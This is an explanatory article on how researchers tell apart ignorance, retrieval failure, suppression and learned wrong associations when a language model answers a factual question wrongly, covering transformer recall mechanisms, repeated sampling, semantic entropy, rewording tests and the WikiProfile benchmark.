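# Ignorance, retrieval failure or suppression: how to find out why a language model gave a wrong answer

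## What are the possible reasons for a wrong answer?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. If it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", it makes a factual error of the kind researchers call a hallucination. The gold answer, the one the tester holds to be correct, is Canberra. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. Whatever the model has retained about Australia is stored in those numbers.

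When a model names the wrong capital for a country, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model's parameters may contain nothing about the capital. They may contain the fact, but the question failed to bring it out. Or something in the conversation or the training may have interfered with an answer the model would otherwise have got right. The right fix depends on the cause. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that an instruction to be factual fixed 9 to 51% of errors on questions a model could otherwise answer, but at most 3.2% of errors on questions where it had never produced the answer.

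Even a model's written reasoning may not show why its answer was wrong. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces what DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, wrote when asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The model wrote that Sydney "is the capital" and then placed the building in Petersham. Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so a reader cannot tell whether the model mistook it for the national capital or correctly meant the state capital.

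### Four histories behind one sentence

A model is ignorant of a fact when its parameters do not hold it. Asked for Australia's capital, an ignorant model still names a city, and a large, often-mentioned Australian city is a likely guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of guessing among many possible answers. An open model was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Guesses about a capital may vary less because there are few plausible cities. Rewording the question cannot supply the missing fact, so the model needs more training data that contains it or an outside source such as a search engine.

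Retrieval failure means that the model's parameters hold the fact but the question did not bring it out. (The term does not refer here to searching documents, which engineers also call retrieval.) *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of Canberra, which a model may recall more easily as Australia's capital if it first runs through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt helped a little, raising scores by 0.8 points on average across four models and two sets of trivia questions. Training for recall helped more. Ma and Hewitt rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct final answers on one of those sets, TriviaQA, and its score on unseen questions from the set rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, its score rose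 only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Some of the gain may be better guessing, because the trained model often reached the right answer sooner without richer reasoning.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning lets a model recall simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. But they also found that when the model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

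Suppression occurs when the model would have given the right answer, but context, an instruction or training kept it from the output. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses a prompt that states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" may well answer "Warsaw" once the false sentence is deleted, so deleting it both tests for suppression and removes it. (Whether "London" is an error here is debatable, since the model may take the prompt as an instruction to play along.) The general remedy is to remove whatever is suppressing the answer, which is easy when it is a sentence in the prompt and much harder when it is an effect of training.

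These three diagnoses leave out wrong associations, which are false or misleading links learned in training that produce the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name occurs with "Chicago" so often in training text that a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. The link between "Australia" and "Sydney" could easily cause a similar error about Australia's capital.

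In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such links by inventing 20,000 people whose surnames determined attributes such as birth city and employer with an adjustable probability. As the link grew stronger, models recalled the people in their training data less well. They also declined less often to answer questions about people who were not in that data, despite being trained to say "I don't know". Models of up to a billion parameters did no better than small ones. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and other deployed models. The more often the things named in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more confident and repeatable the answers were, even when they were wrong. Appearing in the same articles is only a proxy for a spurious link, but the pattern fits the controlled experiment.

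The remedy here is to correct what the model learned. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that one way to do this is to reset the upper layers after training on narrative text, which removes much of the learned word co-occurrence and lets the model learn the underlying fact better. The experiments covered only new facts added to an already trained model.

A wrong association can occur together with one of the other three diagnoses. It explains why the model answered Sydney, whereas ignorance, retrieval failure and suppression explain why it didn't answer Canberra. The errors about Wang and colleagues' unseen people combine a wrong association with ignorance, because the model had never read about them. The Obama error more likely combines it with retrieval failure, since a model trained on so much text about him has probably seen Honolulu mentioned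 too.

Some errors are hard to classify even with these finer distinctions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a trace in which a model asked for the capital of Greece recalls Athens, then expresses doubt and settles on Thessaloniki, without any outside pressure. The model's own preceding text may have suppressed the correct answer, or the error may come from a strong link between Greece and its second city. The trace alone does not show which explanation is right.

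### The parts of a transformer that the tests touch

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

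Every layer has two working parts. The attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much the current token should draw on itself and on each earlier token, and copies information over in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and many researchers regard it as the main store of factual associations. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

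h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds, and m(l) is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can read it at an intermediate layer, delete one term, or replace it with a vector from another run. Most tests on model internals use one of these operations.

After the last layer, the output step uses the vector at the final position to give every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2) a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model always picks the top token, the Australian error means that "Sydney" had a higher logit than "Canberra" at the word "is". If the model samples from the probabilities, it can produce "Sydney" even when "Canberra" has the higher logit.

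### Three steps of recall, and where each can fail

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how these parts cooperate when a model completes a factual sentence correctly. In the form that later papers give it, the account has three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of its name, here "Australia", they add many attributes of the thing named.
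2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. Upper layers extract the one attribute that the question asks for.

Geva and colleagues describe the middle step slightly differently. In their account, the relation ("capital of") first reaches the last token, where it serves as a query to extract the attribute from the enriched subject.

Their evidence comes from about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. When they read the vector for the subject "Iron Man" as if it were the model's final vector, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of such related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right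 answer fell by up to 60%. In 68% of queries, the final answer was already the top token in attention's output at the last token in some layer.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still start from this account but correct parts of it. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models but found that early attention matters more in models built on Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. The set usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of facts they found a second set that also worked. It is unclear whether a model ever uses this second set when nobody interferes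 with it. Either way, the idea that each fact is located in a single layer looks wrong.

The account describes how a model recalls a fact correctly, but it also suggests where recall might fail. Ignorance would cause a failure at the first step, because the early layers would have no capital to add to the subject's vector. Retrieval could also fail there if the wording does not trigger the stored fact, or later if the fact reaches the vector but the upper layers do not extract it. A wrong association would show up at extraction, with Sydney scoring higher than the right answer. Suppression by the prompt should also show up late, with a competing answer overriding the right one, though pressure from the prompt could in principle stop the right answer from forming at all.

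Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted real errors into failures of enrichment and failures of extraction. They counted an error as a failure of enrichment if the right answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any MLP's output at the subject, and as a failure of extraction otherwise. Extraction accounted for 78% of errors in Llama-2 and 70% in Pythia, but only 33% in GPT-J. In extraction errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, as we would expect if the model had learned a wrong association. However, the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, so "Canberra" could rank there merely because it is related to Australia. Failures of enrichment are also ambiguous, because the right answer would be missing from the early layers'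 output whether the model lacked the fact or had stored it but not triggered it.

In most of the failed recalls that Jiang and colleagues studied, the right answer never emerged at any layer, but in some it emerged in the middle layers and later layers pushed it back down. The prompts contained no falsehood and no pressure, so losing the right answer in later layers is not by itself a sign of suppression in the sense used here.

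Cheang and colleagues tested directly for associations by blocking attention from the subject tokens and measuring how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. By this measure, 1,406 of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors (16%) came from an association with the subject. The share was closer to 30% for subjects with the most-read Wikipedia pages, a group that would include Australia. These figures depend on the cut-off, and some correct answers would also fall below it.

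Associated errors are also hard to detect. Studies in this area often measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a false answer, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On Llama-3-8B, existing detectors reached 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without an association and 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mostly track whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

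### When does a model "know" a fact?

All of these diagnoses depend on whether the model had the right answer, which has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to test for it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and a paraphrase of it with "Hamburg". They set out five philosophical definitions of knowledge and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about which one to apply.

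Three tests of whether a model knows a fact are in common use. The most lenient requires the model to reproduce the fact in at least one context. A much stricter one requires right answers across different phrasings. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses both, calling a fact "encoded" if it passes the lenient test and "known" if it passes the strict one. The third test, used in *Inside-Out* (2025), is whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of which answer it would give. For example, a model could complete an encyclopedia passage with "Canberra", answer wrongly when asked which country Canberra governs, and still rank Canberra above Sydney as Australia's capital.

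In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) measured how often tests of the same fact in different formats give different results. They followed 230 facts, including country capitals, through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B, asking for each fact in six formats such as fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model already produced a fact in one format but did not produce it in another by the time it should have. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model was still poor at the second format, since they counted a format as mastered once the model got a quarter of the facts right in it.

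A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In OLMo-2-7B, Elhelo and colleagues found small groups of attention heads and MLP units whose removal cut performance on facts about official languages by 29 to 89% in one format, but by at most 8% in other formats. To that extent, the model does not rely on a single stored copy of a fact for every question. Its parameters could encode Canberra in a way that works for a fill-in-the-blank sentence but not for a multiple-choice question, and a tester who used only one of these formats would report either knowledge or ignorance, depending on the format.

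## What does asking again and rephrasing show?

One answer in one format is weak evidence of what a model's parameters hold. The easiest way to get more evidence is to ask the same question many times, then rephrase it. Outsiders can do both with closed models because neither requires access to their internals.

### From ten answers to two numbers

A model that always picks the top token (greedy decoding) gives much the same answer every time, so asking again helps only if the model samples from its probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. At temperature 1 the model uses them unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely.

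Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a now common way to use the samples in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. In the 2024 version, the researchers draw ten answers at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A second language model makes these judgements. They then compute the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

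SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the draws that fall into group c, and the sum runs over all groups. A tester who has the gold answer can also calculate the hit rate, the share of draws in the gold answer's group.

Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times, and it answers "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice. The hit rate is 20%. The semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Eight "Canberra" and two "Sydney" would also give 0.50, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right.

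This makes semantic entropy useful for detecting errors without an answer key. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed over the exact wording. It is less useful for explaining them. Farquhar and colleagues call the errors it catches, which change from one draw to the next, "confabulations" and attribute them to a lack of knowledge. But in their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one that differs by a single letter. The model may be guessing between two familiar names, or it may hold the fact and recall it unreliably.

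### What a miss and a lucky hit are worth

If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The table shows how often that happens.

| Chance of the right answer per draw | All of 6 draws miss | All of 128 draws miss | All of 1,000 draws miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 10% | 53% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
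| 1% | 94% | 28% | <0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 37% |

An answer that the model gives with probability 0.001 will be missing from 1,000 draws more than a third of the time. *FAITH* (2026) treats six failed draws as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, because it assumes that a model with the knowledge would answer correctly half the time. But a model may store a fact and produce it much less often than that. Some answers that never appear in 1,000 draws still come first when a probe ranks the candidates.

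The sampling settings also change p. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds between two one-token answers, so a split of 90% to 10% becomes roughly 99% to 1%. Farquhar and colleagues also discard the least likely tokens at each step. This does little harm to a measurement of spread, but it can make a rare answer impossible to draw. A tester looking for rare answers should sample at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens.

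Hits can mislead too, because an ignorant model sometimes guesses correctly. If it spreads its guesses evenly over five Australian cities, including Canberra, it will name Canberra at least once in ten draws 89% of the time. On average it will do so twice, as in the example above. An ignorant model guessing someone's birthday would hit the right day in ten draws only 2.7% of the time. A single correct sample is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a capital but much stronger evidence that it knows a birthday, and the tester has to compare the hit rate with what guessing would produce. Even with many draws, a few hits may be noise. For this reason, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), who drew 128 answers per question in *Beyond Reasoning*, left questions with one or two hits out of part of their analysis.

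Sampling more answers does not help distinguish knowledge from guessing if the model's guesses favor one answer. A model that answers "Indian Ocean" to every question about an ocean trench will be right about the Java Trench every time. Asking about trenches in other oceans would expose the habit.

Repeated sampling can give a precise estimate for a whole question set without giving one for each fact. Calderon and colleagues draw eight responses per question and show that this is enough to estimate the share of facts a model gets right more than half the time to within about half a percentage point. But if the model's true hit rate on a single fact is 40%, more than half of the eight answers will still be right about 17% of the time.

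### Right six times, then wrong

Simhi and colleagues had models answer each question several times in the 2024 study that drew the distinction between ignorance and error despite knowledge. They gave Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B short-answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries). Each model saw three solved examples, then answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. An answer counted as right only if it contained the gold answer word for word.

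If all six answers were wrong, the error received the label HK−, for a hallucination without the knowledge. If all six were right, Simhi and colleagues asked the question again under a changed prompt. A wrong answer at this stage received the label HK+, for a hallucination despite the knowledge. There were four kinds of changed prompt:

- "Truthful" adds an instruction to be accurate.
- "Persona" asks for help in the voice of some character, such as a nervous grandmother.
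- "Alice-Bob" tells a story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test.
- "Snowballing" puts three questions with false answers before the real one, for instance giving Berlin as the capital of France.

When the prompt was changed, models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Snowballing caused the most errors, at 11 to 24%. The Truthful prompt also caused errors on 4 to 5% of such questions from TriviaQA and 8 to 12% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

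The wording may not fully explain these errors. The Truthful prompt also had one solved example instead of three, and the number of examples matters. When Simhi and colleagues removed the examples altogether in a separate check, up to about a fifth of the knowledge labels changed.

HK+ also covers more than one diagnosis. Snowballing errors are suppression, since false statements in the context displace an answer the model otherwise gives. The Arctic fox error looks more like a retrieval failure, because the added instruction contained no falsehood and did not favour any particular animal.

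The study leaves out every question that a model got right between one and five times out of six, so it would give no label to a model that sometimes answers "Sydney" and sometimes "Canberra". This middle group is only about 5% of questions, but errors despite knowledge are rare too. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), reports that for Llama on TriviaQA the middle group has 816 questions, nearly as many as the 842 HK+ errors that the Truthful prompt produced.

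Results from one model are a poor guide to another. Where two models both knew the answers, their HK+ errors overlapped by only 10 to 36%. A simple classifier trained on a model's own activations correctly identified answers as HK+, HK− or correct about half the time under the milder prompts and 60 to 70% of the time under Snowballing, compared with 33% for guessing.

### How much does a corrected answer prove?

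The request to be factual, which Simhi and colleagues tried as a remedy, can also serve as a test of knowledge. With Llama on TriviaQA in the Truthful setting, it corrected 19.4% of HK+ errors and 1.6% of HK− errors. A tester can turn these rates into a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing a correction if the model knew the fact, divided by the chance of seeing one if it did not:

19.4 / 1.6 ≈ 12

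Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds start even, a correction raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92% that the model knew the fact. If the answer stays wrong, the ratio is 80.6 / 98.4, or 0.82, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 45%. The request fails on four out of five HK+ errors, so its failure is very weak evidence of ignorance.

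Even odds are too high a starting point. In this setting, Llama made 842 HK+ errors and 7,356 HK− errors, so it made only about 10% of the labelled errors despite knowing the answer. From that 10%, a correction raises the probability that Llama knew the answer to 58%, and no correction lowers it to 9%.

The ratio is rough because it rests on eight corrected HK− errors out of 500. Sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 6 to 25. The same calculation gives ratios between 3.5 and 25 across the other models, question sets and prompts.

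The labels limit the calculation more seriously. HK− means that all six low-temperature draws were wrong, so the group includes retrieval failures as well as facts the model never learned. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrected HK− errors to wrong labels. If they are right, a correction is stronger evidence of knowledge than 12 to 1, because a model that lacked the fact would almost never produce one. A failed correction would be even weaker evidence of ignorance, because some of the uncorrected HK− errors would also involve stored facts. But if some of the corrections are lucky guesses, they prove less about the individual answer, and we cannot tell from the labels which explanation is right.

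The researchers also provoked the HK+ errors with their own prompts, and errors in ordinary use may respond differently. Either way, someone who doubts an answer can do better by asking the bare question six times than by asking the model to be accurate, because that test defines the labels.

*HACK* also tried to check the labels by steering. This meant averaging a model's internal activations over wrong answers and over right ones, then adding the difference to the activations while the model answered. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of HK+ errors and 5 to 7% of HK− errors. This gap supports the labels if steering can only bring out what the parameters already hold. The corrected HK− errors suggest that the parameters held some of those facts after all, though a steered model can also make a lucky guess.

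### Looking for a wording that works

A user who has just received a wrong answer has to work in the opposite direction, from the error to a wording that repairs it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turned this into a procedure. They ask a question in equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings, and take care that no version adds a hint. If any version yields the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion" and treat the fact as accessible. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". (Their use of this word is almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues', for whom a confabulation varies between draws.)

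The labels became fairly stable after about ten of the 30 paraphrases in each question's pool. Trying more wordings can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of errors labelled confabulation is only an upper bound on the share that involve facts the model cannot reach.

That bound may be loose. Among the errors that at least one paraphrase corrected, only 17% of paraphrases corrected the median error with a Gemma model, and 13% with a Llama model. If paraphrases were independent, ten paraphrases would all fail to correct such an error 16 to 25% of the time.

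A model can also pass this test by luck, because one correct answer is enough for the label. A model that guesses among five cities will eventually pass if the question is reworded enough times. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer noticeably more probable than the original question did, which rules out hints in the wording but not lucky guesses.

Still, a quick rewording test is much better than none. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles. About 15% concluded that the models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether the errors persisted when the wording, instructions or sampling changed.

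### When training makes rare answers reliable

If a model gives the right answer once in fifty draws, further sampling will measure that rate more precisely but will not show where the answer comes from. Yang and colleagues approached the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and it earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the training could not have taught the facts in the test.

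Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46%, and two other models of about the same size gained 13 to 14 points. Picking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models barely helped, because the right answer was seldom the most common one.

Yang and colleagues took every test question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding before the training, and counted the right answers among 128 samples from the model at that stage. When 9 to 16 of the samples were right, the trained model's greedy answer was right about 52% of the time, rising to about 84% when 65 or more were right. Even when no sample was right, the trained models answered 6 to 13% of the questions correctly.

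Overall, one or two draws after training found as many right answers as 16 or 32 draws had found before. With 256 draws, the gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the facts were in the parameters. They call the facts suppressed, but they identify nothing that held the answers back, so retrieval failure is the better description. For the questions with many hits, this seems to me the most natural reading of the data.

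The case is weaker for the questions with no hits, because a model can also learn to guess better, and Yang and colleagues did not control for guessing.

The marking may also exaggerate the gain. Another language model judged the answers, and people checked 200 of its verdicts. Of the 100 answers from before training, people accepted 56 and the judge 45. Of the 100 from after training, people accepted 64 and the judge 59. The gain was therefore 14 points by the judge's verdicts but 8 by people's, which suggests that the trained models also learned to phrase their answers more clearly. The sample is small, but the judge could likewise have rejected some right answers among the 128 draws.

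The method made little difference on SimpleQA, a hard benchmark where the models started at 4 to 5%. Training changed their scores by less than a percentage point in either direction. The models may have lacked the facts, or they may have produced right answers too rarely for the reward to strengthen them.

### The same wrong answer every time

Resampling is least informative when every draw gives the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between draws, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that were the same in all 15.

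A model may give a steady wrong answer even when it has a better one. *FAITH* classes an error as a lack of knowledge when every draw is wrong and all of them agree, but Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* why this is unsafe. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six draws and asked them again, either with the Alice-Bob story or in the voice of a child with a school project. They then measured the model's certainty in its wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

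Between 10 and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold, even though the model could produce the right answer to all of these questions. Confident errors also recurred when the prompt changed. With Llama on TriviaQA, the two prompts shared 27% of their confident errors by the first measure, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Of the three warning methods tested, the one based on repeated sampling missed the most errors.

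Semantic entropy is near zero whenever one answer dominates, whatever made it dominate, and each of the diagnoses can have that effect:

- **Ignorance:** a model that has never met the fact may always make the same obvious guess. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests questions that depend on a definition the model does not have. Disagreement across ten draws separated DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of only 0.62.
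- **Retrieval failure:** the right answer may have a small probability under this wording, and so lose in nearly every draw.
- **Suppression:** a false sentence or a user's stated opinion stays in the prompt and pushes every draw the same way.
- **Wrong association:** a link learned in training favours the same wrong answer each time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for semantic entropy.

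In multiple-choice tests, agreement between answers may have nothing to do with their content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions in GPQA, a set of hard science problems, no matter which of several people ran the test. Shuffling the options showed that part of this confidence came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

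Models that reason before they answer are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, keeping the parameters the same. The tests used five sets of mathematics, science and general multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking again.

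## Can a cue or the original context bring the fact out?

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample and for every rewording of the question, a tester who knows the correct answer can supply the text that probably surrounded the fact in the training data, let the model reason before answering, or give it the start of the correct answer. Such help makes it easier for the model to recall a fact it has stored, but also to guess one it hasn't.

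### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues used the original passage to test 13 models in February 2026. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two tasks test whether the model stores the fact. In one, the model continues the article's text from the words "along with bassist". In the other, it receives much the same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more questions come without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for what the article names second (here, Paterson), and two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is phrased the way an ordinary user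 might ask it. Each of these four questions also has a multiple-choice version.

Each model gave eight responses to every question at temperature 1, and another language model graded them. If g(q) is the share of gradable responses to question q that are right, then:

- a fact is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks
- a fact is known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage

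The models did the passage tasks without thinking, meaning that they didn't write out any reasoning before answering, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored. They answered the other questions both with and without thinking. Based on the results, the facts fall into five profiles. The percentage of facts in each profile is shown here for three of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
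|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

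According to the passage test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Increasing model size mostly improved storage. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32%.

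OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models at the top of this table. The newer *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models, including the open-weight Kimi-K3, on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, each with more than one answer documented in sources. The leading models gave at least one verified answer to all but 2.2 to 2.7% of the questions, though they often left out some of the answers. Giving one of several accepted answers is much easier than passing all four WikiProfile questions, so this low failure rate does not show that recall failures have disappeared.

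### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes four out of four. A model that names Paterson both times but the band only once has passed three of the four, so it counts as failing to recall the fact.

This difference would create recall failures even if the passage had no effect. Suppose a model answers every question about a fact correctly 60% of the time, with or without the passage. If passing a question means getting more than half of eight responses right, the model passes about 59% of questions. It then passes at least one of the two passage tasks 84% of the time and all four of the other questions 12% of the time, so about 73% of facts would count as encoded but not directly known.

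Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with pass marks as high as 99% and found the same overall pattern. But a higher pass mark does not correct the imbalance between "any one" and "all four".

The comparison is fairer if the tester asks for the same answer with and without the passage. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of its encoded facts, and all four questions for about 65%. Dropping the reverse questions therefore removes roughly half of its apparent recall failures.

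Wording seems to matter much less than direction. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between success rates on the Wikipedia-like questions and the natural ones. But these tests compare overall rates, which would still match if some facts passed only in the Wikipedia-like wording and as many others passed only in the natural wording.

For a single wrong answer to a direct question, the profile is less useful than the narrower finding that the passage restores the answer, because a fact can be classed as a "recall failure" based on a reverse question that the user never asked.

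### Did the passage remind the model or inform it?

Even the narrower result could reflect either recall or inference, because a passage of around 100 words can help a model infer a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, but they had a language model decide which ones were guessable, using written instructions. One example given in the instructions as hard enough describes the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens and stops just before saying that it hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". A model that knows the 1896 Games took place in Athens could fill that gap without having read that the stadium hosted them.

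Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the text. But a larger model knows more about each subject and can infer more from the same passage. A useful control would use the same tasks with events from after a model's training ended, since the model could complete those passages only by inference. Searching the training text could also show whether it contained the fact.

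The choice of facts also makes a high score more likely. Calderon and colleagues used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles because models had probably trained on them, so the figure of 95 to 98% does not describe facts in general.

Failing both passage tasks is stronger evidence of ignorance than failing a bare question, but it isn't conclusive. For about 3% of the facts, GPT-5 mini failed both tasks but answered all four questions correctly with thinking turned on. It may have inferred those answers, or it may store some facts that the passage tasks didn't detect.

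### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues found that recall fails most often for rare facts and reverse questions. They compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled only 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. If the passage test is sound, most of this model's errors on rare facts are retrieval failures, although researchers have usually attributed such errors to missing knowledge.

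Models' trouble with reverse questions is called the reversal curse. In an example from *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. The effect is milder on WikiProfile, where GPT-5 passes both reverse questions for 74% of its encoded facts and both direct questions for 83%.

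The gap disappears when the questions are multiple choice with four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the options supply the name that the model could not produce. When asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, a model can check who the bassist was in each band listed. That requires only the link from band to bassist, which is the direction in which the article states the fact.

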